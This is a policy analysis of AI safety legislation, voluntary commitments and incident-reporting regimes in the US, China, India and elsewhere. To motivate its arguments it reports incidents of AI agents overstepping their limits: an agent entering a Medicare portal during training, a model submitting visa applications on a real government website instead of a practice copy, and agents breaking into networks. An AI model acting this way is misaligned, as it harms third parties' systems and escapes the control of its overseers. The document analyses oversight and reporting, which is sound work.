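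A duty of care has an advantage over a list of required documents because it also covers dangers that lawmakers did not foresee. If agents start breaking into computers during tests, a developer that keeps connecting them to the internet is hardly taking reasonable steps, even if its framework permits this. The disadvantage is that companies learn what "reasonable" means only when a regulator or court tells them, so much would depend on whether the secretary published guidance.

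The talks have not produced a bill. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) describes disputes over how far the legislation should go. At the end of September, Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement yet and that the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). That left only the few weeks between the election and the new Congress.

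Anthropic's draft would limit government intervention to imminent catastrophic risk. If tests showed that a new agent regularly broke into small companies' networks, the government could ask the developer to fix this before release under the senators' duty of care. Under Anthropic's draft it might have to wait, because no single break-in is likely to kill fifty people or cost a billion dollars. But Anthropic's approach gives officials less room to hold up a model for political or commercial reasons, which is a real danger when one official decides.

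On 7 October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's leading Democrat, released a framework of principles that would give the federal government a role in testing models (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). Government tests could give officials evidence that did not come from the developer or an auditor it pays, but they could not replace incident reports because they would miss what happens outside the tests.

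The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) released in outline on 19 November. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government a targeted emergency power. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill's text is still to come, so its definition of an incident and its deadlines remain open. It differs from the FRONTIER Act most clearly on state law. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and states could adopt stronger protections.

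### How much state law the FRONTIER Act would displace

In March 2026 the White House called for broad pre-emption of state AI laws and "light-touch" federal regulation (Latham & Watkins, *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act is much narrower. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic or safety risks, undergo outside audits related to those risks, or report related incidents.

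States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate companies that use AI, and set conditions for their own purchases. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on claims of deceptive statements and public nuisance, could probably continue. A state might even be able to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, because a ban is not a disclosure, audit or report. A court might look for a way to avoid that result, since it would be strange to let states ban a model but not require documents about it.

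The meaning of "new" in this clause is also unclear. The sponsors intend to displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but a state could argue that an obligation it adopted before the federal law is not new. Even the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, describes the clause as taking precedence over "new state laws".

If the clause does cover existing laws, it would leave a gap before the federal duties begin, because the bill sets no later start date for pre-emption, which would therefore begin on enactment. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, California would immediately lose the power to enforce its reporting duty, but the federal reporting mechanism might not open until 30 June, and developers would have until 1 January 2028 to publish federal frameworks. Congress could close the gap by delaying pre-emption until the federal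 duties begin. The delay would add little burden for companies, since they already comply with California's law.

### The case for one national rule

A developer trains one model and sells it in all fifty states. If California and New York required different independent tests, the developer would have to run both on the same model, perhaps without learning anything from the second. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, the libertarian Cato Institute's critique of Cantwell's framework, that a federal law can help consumers and industry only if it pre-empts state law, because patchworks of state law in other digital fields have been costly and confusing. The usual example is privacy, where Congress never passed a general law and about twenty states wrote their own.

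Uniformity may also improve safety. One federal office that receives every report can notice if three companies' agents have exploited the same flaw. It can also check the reports against classified intelligence, which a state emergency office generally cannot do.

So far, however, the patchwork of state laws for frontier developers is small. The three laws share most of their definitions, and a company that reports within 72 hours meets all their deadlines. The cost argument is therefore mainly about what states may do next, such as Newsom's plan for independent testing during training. Congress could also create a single federal office without pre-empting state laws. It could still let states add duties, or let companies satisfy state reporting rules with a copy of the federal report.

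Congress may be unable to pass a federal law without pre-emption. Obernolte has presented the bill as a way to give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)), and some members who would never vote for new duties alone might accept them in exchange for uniform rules. Someone who thinks the federal duties are stronger than the state ones, as they are on incidents, could reasonably make that trade.

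### The case for leaving the states free

States passed frontier laws while Congress was still debating. If those laws prove too weak, a state legislature can amend them in a year, but a federal law may stay unchanged for decades. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

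The July changes addressed some critics' concerns. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the consumer group Public Knowledge now supports the bill because the sponsors narrowed the pre-emption. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, had concerns about the June draft but called the FRONTIER Act the strongest safety proposal so far, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

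But the sponsors also removed the three-year limit. The June draft would have forced Congress to revisit the question in 2029 or 2030, whereas the FRONTIER Act displaces state rules indefinitely. Because the regulator can only raise the Act's thresholds, this could leave some dangerous models regulated by neither level of government. Suppose that in 2029 the most dangerous models need only 3 × 10^25 operations. The federal duties would not cover them, and a state that tried to require incident reports would face an argument that pre-emption applies anyway, since the clause refers to AI models generally, not only to frontier models.

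The courts could create a similar gap. A developer might challenge the publication duties as compelled speech under the First Amendment. If it won, the bill has no provision that would then end the pre-emption of state disclosure laws. An expiry date and a clause linking pre-emption to the federal duties would deal with most of these problems. Developers would still get uniform rules for as long as the federal rules worked.

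### Who should set the standards

In a coalition letter, the signatories demand that the government, not companies, set the safety standards for advanced AI. Jacobs similarly complains that "the companies write their own rules" while their models hack other companies. A developer that writes its own standard benefits from making it lenient, and competition adds to this incentive because a company that tests for an extra month may lose customers to one that doesn't. A common government standard removes that disadvantage. US civil aviation already works this way. Manufacturers do much of the testing, but a federal agency sets the requirements and certifies the aircraft.

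The FRONTIER Act goes partway towards this. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would review them every year. If those requirements were specific, a developer could no longer satisfy the law with a vague promise of "appropriate precautions". But *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, calls this authority "narrow". The verifiers would also propose their own benchmarks and methods for the Under Secretary to approve, so the government would have more control over who judges safety than over the standards they use.

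Direct cost is a weak objection to going further for very large developers. Each has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, so a $20 million review would add at most 0.2 percent. Delay is a stronger objection. If a government test held back a useful medical model for three months, some of the harm would fall on patients, and a foreign competitor might gain customers. Standards that apply only to the most capable models limit this problem but do not remove it.

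A better objection is that regulators are too slow. CISA had two years to propose a rule on cyber incidents, a subject it knew well, and still could not finish on time. If an AI regulator took four years to write a testing standard, the models it was written for would no longer be in use. This is a good reason to let the regulator issue short interim rules and revise them often, but a weaker reason to leave standards to companies, since Congress can also write a few basic requirements into the statute, as the FRONTIER Act does with its incident triggers.

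The hardest objection is that developers know their models much better than officials do, and even developers cannot measure some of the risks. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a close reading of the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June, points out that the framework's audits and evaluations rely on methods that do not yet exist. A government that made such tests compulsory could give people false confidence. But a company that writes its own standard lacks the same methods and has an additional reason to call the result good enough.

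A regulator can learn by testing models itself and by reading incident reports, but it needs people who understand the tests and the reports. The FRONTIER Act would create an office that could set minimum requirements, but it would not fund the office to hire experts to write them.

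## Voluntary commitments: the White House Accord and its forerunners

With no AI safety bill close to passing Congress, the White House asked AI companies for promises. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made similar promises to the White House in 2023, did not sign.

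### What the Accord commits companies to

The text is very short. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes it at length. Each company promises to set up four "layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
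- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether someone fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all this and receives everyone's reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and accepted that Congress or regulators might make the four layers compulsory.

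*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that the promise about hacking follows directly from that summer's incidents. The promise expressly covers training, so it applies to an internal model like the one that entered the Medicare portal. The EU's AI Act is much less clear on this point. But the Accord does not define a frontier model or specify how effective a control must be.

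The Accord does not appear to require companies to report incidents to the government, the victim or the public. Companies must have processes for resolving problems promptly, but a company could meet that requirement by fixing the flaw and informing only its board. If OpenAI had fully followed the Accord in August 2026, its directors would have heard about the Medicare intrusion, but Services Australia might still not have heard until September.

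The people who check compliance all work for the company or under contract to it. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended" but, as in Illinois, is not required to judge whether the company's rules are strict enough. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes a more demanding arrangement that is common in corporate governance. Internal auditors are independent of senior management, report directly to the board, and evaluate whether risk management is adequate as well as whether it works. The Accord includes the board committee but does not require the internal team to be independent of the managers whose work it checks. It also does not require anyone to publish an auditor's findings.

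The Accord appears to have no penalty for breaking it and no procedure for leaving it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. As with Australia's voluntary standard, a company that falsely claimed to comply could still face a deception claim under general law. Openly withdrawing would be legally safer because it would deceive nobody.

The president could also punish a company politically, for instance by steering government purchases elsewhere, but it is unclear how far he would go against an ally. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the Accord for the company, and that he and his wife gave US$25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

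### The deadlines agreed in December

The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
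|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene the independent board committee |

These commitments are voluntary, like the Accord itself. A company has to hire its auditor by New Year, but the audit has no deadline. The minimum standards are internal, so they could differ between the six companies. The order is also slightly odd, because the auditors will arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to check. They could help write the standards, but would then be auditing their own work.

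### A demand for incident reports

The administration asked for incident reports separately, and only after another incident. One of Anthropic's models was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. Officials processed none of them. Anthropic told the department on 8 October, about five months after the first application.

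The task force responded by telling AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

A statement by a White House task force does not normally create a legal duty for private companies. The administration would need a statute to do that, and it does not appear to have named one. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, by contrast, relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

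Only one of the four elements of a reporting duty, the addressee, is reasonably clear. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the defence department, is building a system through which companies will report to federal officials. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, says the system should give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Users write them all the time, so if every jailbreak triggered a report, there would be far more reports than anyone could read. The reporting period is "immediately", which is strict but leaves unclear whether a company may first find out what happened. The consequence is a warning that late notification "will not be tolerated".

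The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, which resembles the protection that Australia's rapid review suggested. Limiting liability would make early reporting less risky for companies, though state attorneys general could still sue.

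### Pre-release testing by security agencies

Trump had already set up another voluntary programme by executive order in early June 2026. Under it, developers can give national security agencies access to their models with the strongest hacking abilities for review in the 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that the government cannot approve or block a launch.

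The programme tests the model itself, whereas the Accord's auditors examine the company's controls. If an agency found that a new model could exploit a flaw in widely used hospital software, it could warn the software's developer before the model was released to the public. The warning would be useful even if the agency could not block the release, because a month may be long enough to fix the flaw.

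But a developer can skip the review or release the model before the agencies have finished, and a company whose rivals release models every few weeks has a reason to do so. Pre-release testing also misses models that nobody plans to release, so OpenAI would have had no occasion to submit the Medicare agent.

### NIST's framework, and how a voluntary text becomes binding

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Congress had told it in 2020 to write one. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out what the system will do and whom it could harm), measure (test it) and manage (deal with the most important risks first). It does not set an acceptable level of risk, and NIST does not certify companies that use it.

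In July 2024, NIST added a generative AI profile to the framework, listing twelve risks and suggested actions for each. A year later, in its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. NIST does not appear to have published a revised version, so the 2023 text is still the one to cite. NIST has published newer drafts on narrower subjects, including a second draft on misuse of powerful models in January 2025 and a preliminary cybersecurity profile for AI in December 2025.

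On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published the newest text, which is closer to the incidents of 2026. It sets out voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

NIST's generative AI profile already has legal effect in Texas. The state's AI statute, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to companies that discover their own violation through an internal review and substantially comply with the profile or another recognised framework. The statute refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, so the defence changes whenever NIST revises it.

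Contracts can make a voluntary standard binding. The US defence department requires contractors that handle sensitive information to follow NIST Special Publication 800-171, a cybersecurity standard that binds nobody by itself. MORSECORP, a defence contractor, reported a score of 104 against that standard, on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. An outside consultant later put the score at −142. In 2025 the company paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. An agency that buys AI could write NIST's AI framework into its contracts too, but it would have to turn the framework's "measure" and "manage" functions into requirements an inspector can check.

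The MORSECORP case is also a good argument for outside auditors. The company's own assessment was wrong by 246 points.

### How companies kept the promises of 2023

The Biden White House obtained eight commitments from seven companies in July 2023 and from eight more companies that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, invite outsiders to report flaws and publish what their models could and could not do.

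The July group's promises about models covered only those more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time. The September group's covered only those more powerful than the most advanced model each company had already built. A company could therefore release a fairly capable model that the commitments didn't cover, if it had already built a better one. The promises were to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Congress has passed none, so the promises arguably still apply.

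*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scores all sixteen companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, using what the companies had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

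A company may score zero there only because it does not describe its security in public, even if its weights are well protected. Sensible security teams keep some details private. A company can also earn points by describing a safeguard that its staff routinely ignore. Scores like these also cannot show whether a commitment changed what a company did. Most large software companies, for example, would have invited outsiders to report security flaws anyway.

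A high disclosure score is little evidence that a company can control its models. OpenAI ranked first, yet ten months after the study appeared, OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal. The break-in does not make the score wrong, because none of the eight commitments was a promise to contain agents or to tell the owner of a computer that one had got in. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

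### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, later twenty, made a more demanding promise. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025, to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below that level.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies had published against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 52 percent, so much of the shortfall could have been closed without new research. Almost no company had stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, or at what level of capability it would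 pause development.

Those omissions matter because they concern the promise to stop work on a model, which could cost a company billions to keep, whereas publishing a framework takes some staff time. If the framework doesn't say when to stop, it is nearly impossible to show that the company should have stopped.

The study scores written frameworks, so a careful company with a poorly written one does badly. SaferAI staff wrote the study, and SaferAI campaigns for stricter risk management, so someone less demanding might have chosen gentler criteria. Still, anyone can easily check that the thresholds are missing by reading the frameworks.

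Disputes about conduct have been harder to settle. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, and it published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was meeting them and had labelled the first version "experimental". The commitments do not specify whether an experimental release counts, and nobody had the authority to decide.

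### Canada's code and its lapsed bill

Canada tried to combine a voluntary code with a statute. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, as part of the larger Bill C-27, and launched a voluntary code for generative AI in September 2023 to cover the years before the statute could take effect. Companies that sign the code agree, for example, to keep a database of incidents reported after they release a system, but they do not have to show it to the government.

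The bill would have required the company responsible for a "high-impact system" to notify a minister as soon as feasible if the system's use caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. Including likely harm might have covered some near misses. But the bill left the definition of a high-impact system to later regulations, so members of parliament were voting on duties without knowing who would have to follow them. After much criticism, the government proposed a list of seven kinds of system in late 2023.

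The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025, and companies were still signing the code two months later. The government does not appear to have introduced a successor. In November 2026 it published the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which affirms a "common responsibility" for safe AI but is a diplomatic statement, not a bill. The code was meant as a stopgap but is still Canada's main text on generative AI, and it does not require companies to report to anyone.

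### Whether commitments are worth having

Speed is the clearest advantage. If the companies keep to the December deadlines, each will have an outside auditor about three months after signing the Accord. The audits Illinois requires don't start until 2028. The signatories can also change their standards at a meeting, without waiting for a legislature.

Commitments can also give governments information that would otherwise stay secret. A company may be more willing to let an agency test an unreleased model if the agency cannot fine the company over the results. The visa applications became known because Anthropic reported them. But a law can also compel access, and a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it if the results are embarrassing.

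The main objection is that companies keep only the promises that demand little of them. Some good evidence supports this. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling very capable AI, but Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* the following year that the research team never received it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

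Kaplan's explanation is reasonable from the company's point of view but troubling, because a promise that lasts only as long as competitors behave well will fail when competition is fiercest. A joint accord reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Six companies take on the same burden at once, but Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer are outside the Accord, and a signatory cannot easily tell whether the other five are complying.

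Older industries have had similar trouble. After gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety programme called Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that its members were reducing their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. At that time the programme neither expelled members nor required outside checks. The Accord at least has outside auditors, but it also has no sanction for a company that ignores them.

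Commitments can also affect whether a law follows. Legislators in California and New York made safety frameworks compulsory after the leading companies had started writing them voluntarily, which made it harder for the companies to call the requirement impractical. But a government can also use promises as a reason not to legislate. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports both attitudes on the day of the signing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump.

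## China and India: reporting through cybersecurity rules

Neither China nor India has a dedicated AI safety statute, but both can compel companies to report some AI incidents under their binding rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents. These rules cover a database break-in even when an AI agent carries it out.

### What a borrowed channel misses

A hypothetical app tells farmers how to mix pesticides, using a general-purpose model bought from a developer. After the developer updates the model, the app starts recommending ten times the safe dose of one chemical, and forty farmers fall ill over two weeks. Nobody has attacked the app, it has not gone offline, and no personal data has leaked.

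When the app's owner finds out, its lawyers check the cybersecurity rules for a matching event, such as an intrusion, a leak or an outage. They find none, so the company has nothing to report under them. Other apps built on the same model may be giving the same advice, and no authority can connect the cases. Schwab and colleagues, whose sample includes India, found that every reporting duty requires a single organisation to report on what it controls. None of the rules requires anyone to compare reports across models.

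The borrowed channels in that sample came from four fields: cybersecurity, financial crime, online safety, and data protection and health. Seven of the eight were based on guidance, as Korea's financial-sector channel is. Purpose-built channels are also uncommon. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

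### China's long-delayed AI law

China's State Council, the central government, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. In 2025 it dropped the draft and promised only to advance legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, according to a timeline in Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025).

The preface to the 2026 plan sounds more ambitious, saying the government will accelerate comprehensive AI legislation. But the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) shows no AI law among the fourteen bills the State Council intended to submit that year, or among the others it was preparing. The legislature's plan, published the same day, is also cautious. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quotes it as directing the bodies concerned to research and draft AI legislation,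 which the legislature will review if circumstances allow.

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning commission, again said that China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes that China still has no national AI law. Scholars at Zhejiang University published an unofficial draft in October.

China has no general AI law. The government has instead preferred narrow rules that it can write quickly, an approach that Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar interviewed by Legal Daily, calls "small, fast and flexible". The most important of these rules for AI developers are the Interim Measures of 2023, which cover generative AI services offered to the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must register them with regulators and pass a security assessment before release. The Interim Measures are binding,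 and companies that break them can be punished.

### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

The first draft of the 2025 amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law had no AI clause. The legislature added one before adopting the amendment in October, and the amendment has been in force since 1 January 2026.

The new Article 20 is mostly about promoting AI. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* translates it as saying that the state "shall support fundamental research in artificial intelligence" and the development of key technologies such as algorithms. Article 20 also commits the state to building data and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, reads it as a statement of principle that puts no direct legal duty on most companies. That seems right, since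 Article 20 describes what the state will do. It gives regulators a basis for writing AI rules later, but it doesn't itself require anyone to report incidents.

Other parts of the amendment have more immediate effects. They raise fines for breaking cybersecurity duties and extend the law's reach over conduct abroad, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). China would therefore have a stronger basis for punishing a foreign laboratory whose AI agent broke into a Chinese network, but the amendment does not require the laboratory to report the break-in to anyone.

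### Reporting within one, two or four hours

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, sets out China's detailed reporting rules in a separate measure, in force since 1 November 2025. The deadlines below come from China Law Library's English version of the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*. They run from when the operator becomes aware of the incident.

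| Whose network is affected | Who receives the first report | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | The responsible cybersecurity authority and the police | 1 hour |
| A body under the central government | That body's parent agency, through its cyberspace office | 2 hours |
| Any other operator | The provincial cyberspace administration | 4 hours |

These deadlines are much shorter than those in the EU and American AI laws, but operators can meet them because the first report can be brief. An operator that does not yet know the cause can report what happened, where, and what it has done so far, and send the rest later. It must submit a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident. The authorities also have deadlines; for example, a provincial office must pass a company's report to the national regulator within an hour.

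*China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide by the law firm Zhong Lun, describes four levels of incident severity. Operators have to report only incidents in the top three, which are usually translated as especially major, major and relatively major. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) gives a leak of more than a million people's personal information as an example of a relatively major incident.

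A December 2023 draft of the grading guide, *网络安全事件分级指南*, shows what the regulator had in mind for the highest level. Any one of these would normally qualify:

- critical infrastructure stops completely for more than 6 hours, or loses its main functions for more than 24;
- more than 10 million people lose water, power, heating or transport;
- the personal information of more than 100 million people leaks;
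- direct losses exceed 100 million yuan, about US$14 million.

The final figures may differ, but the guide clearly assesses incidents by disruption, data and money. The measure's definition of an incident also requires harm to networks, information systems or data, though the cause can be an accident or software fault as well as an attack. The pesticide app worked as designed, quickly and without interruption, but its dangerous answers harmed farmers rather than networks, systems or data. The farmers' employer or a hospital might have to report the poisonings under other rules, without learning that a model caused them.

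An agent that quietly reads a few files in someone else's network is more likely to meet the definition, but may fall below the severity threshold. The draft guide has a catch-all for other events that gravely threaten national security or the public interest. With four hours to decide, a cautious company might report under it, but a reluctant one could argue that it doesn't have to.

If an operator reports an incident late, leaves things out or lies, and serious harm results, the regulator must punish both the operator and the responsible staff more heavily. If the operator took suitable precautions, reported properly and limited the damage, the regulator may reduce or waive the penalty. Because this leniency is discretionary, an operator cannot be sure of it when deciding whether to report.

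### Mandatory and recommended standards

Chinese national standards are either mandatory, with the code GB, or recommended, with the code GB/T. Companies may not make, sell or import products that fail a mandatory standard. Recommended standards are voluntary, but a company that publicly declares that it complies with one must then do so.

A recommended standard can acquire legal force when binding rules adopt it. According to Zhong Lun, the incident rules use the grading system of GB/T 20986-2023, a recommended standard for classifying cybersecurity incidents. Companies could once ignore that standard, but now they need its categories to work out whether they have to report an incident.

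Most of China's AI safety texts are still voluntary. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the English titles vary.

| Text | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| GB 45438-2025 | Labels on AI-generated content | Mandatory |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Training data, testing and monitoring of generative AI services | Recommended |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025 | Risks including weapons of mass destruction and loss of control | Guidance |
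| Emergency response guidelines for generative AI, September 2025 | Ten types of incident and four levels of severity | Guidance |

GB/T 45654 is a voluntary standard, but it matters more in practice than that status suggests. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that it turns the goals of the Interim Measures into concrete criteria for the pre-release assessment. A provider could in principle satisfy the regulator in another way, but using the published criteria is surely easier. The standard lists 31 risks, in areas such as prohibited content, discrimination, commercial fairness and reliability.

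In China, the texts that cover the most severe AI risks have the least legal force. The national emergency plan of February 2025 mentions AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, yet Zhang and colleagues find that existing rules mainly address content and ordinary security problems. They recommend requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks and to set a policy in advance for what they will do if a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, made voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, but these do not amount to such a policy. The emergency guidelines name AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models as incidents. Adding those categories to the binding reporting rules would be a modest change that need not wait for a general AI law.

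### India's six-hour duty

India's national cyber response team, CERT-In, issued binding directions in April 2022 under the Information Technology Act 2000. Companies, data centres, online platforms and government bodies must report a listed cyber incident within six hours of noticing it or being told about it. Failure to comply can bring up to a year in prison, a fine or both.

China classifies incidents by size, while India's directions list about twenty kinds of incident that must be reported. These include unauthorised access to computer systems, data leaks, and attacks or suspicious activity affecting AI systems, and an intrusion can qualify even if it affects fewer than a million people. CERT-In later said in its FAQ that the six-hour limit was meant for more serious cases, such as severe intrusions, data breaches and incidents affecting people's safety, so the two countries' rules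 differ less in practice than their texts suggest.

Schwab and colleagues found that newer CERT-In guidelines list AI-assisted exploitation among the events that must be reported within six hours. This covers a criminal who uses a model to break into a bank, but not the pesticide app. Indian rules define a cybersecurity incident by effects such as unauthorised access, loss of service or unauthorised changes to data, and a model that gives bad advice to authorised users causes none of these.

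The directions are also unclear about AI developers, because they do not expressly limit the reporting duty to incidents on a company's own systems. Read literally, they might require a developer that noticed its agent inside an Indian hospital's network to tell CERT-In within six hours. But companies usually understand the duty as applying to the organisation that was attacked, and a developer facing prosecution would argue for that reading.

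### What India has proposed for AI incidents

India published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. They favour existing law over a new AI statute and propose a national database of AI incidents, to which organisations could report without fear of penalties. A few months earlier, a committee set up by the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, issued its FREE-AI report. The report recommended a channel for financial firms to report AI incidents and asked supervisors to "adopt a tolerant, good-faith approach to encourage timely disclosure".

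| Instrument | What it provides | Position |
|---|---|---|
| CERT-In directions, 2022 | Six hours to report listed cyber incidents | In force, with criminal penalties |
| Rules for online platforms, as amended in 2026 | A duty to report material if another statute requires reporting of the offence involved; no period | In force; a platform that fails to act loses its protection from liability for users' content |
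| AI Governance Guidelines, 2025 | A national incident database without penalties | Guidelines published; database proposed, not operating as of 30 July 2026 |
| FREE-AI report, 2025 | Tolerant reporting for financial firms | Advice from a committee |

Either proposal could cover the pesticide app's kind of failure, since neither requires a breach or an outage to trigger a report. Schwab and colleagues found that India was the only one of their twenty jurisdictions to deliberately omit penalties. But a policy document cannot cancel statutory penalties. A company that used the database to report that an agent had broken into a server might also be admitting that it had missed CERT-In's six-hour deadline. The promise of no penalties would be much more convincing if backed by a law like Australia's limited-use protections, extended to criminal cases.

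### Would companies report more without penalties?

The argument for a penalty-free system is that fear of penalties keeps companies from disclosing incidents that only they know about. The protections suggested in Australia's rapid review rest on the same argument.

India took the opposite approach, and weak evidence suggests that its threat of prison did not increase reporting much. The government counted about 1.40 million cyber incidents in 2021 and 1.39 million in 2022, the year the six-hour rule took effect. However, CERT-In finds many incidents through its own monitoring, so the total could hide a change in what companies reported.

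Removing the fine may not be enough, because companies have other things to lose. For example, a developer whose agent has broken into a bank might expect a $2 million fine for the incident and $10 million in lawsuits and lost customers if the news gets out. If it thinks there is a 10 percent chance of being discovered if it says nothing, the expected cost of staying silent is 10 percent of $12 million, or $1.2 million.

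- If it reports and the regulator publishes the case, it loses $12 million.
- If the regulator waives the fine but still publishes, it loses $10 million, so silence remains far cheaper.
- If the regulator also keeps the report confidential, and reporting costs only $1 million in staff time and legal advice, reporting becomes slightly cheaper than silence.

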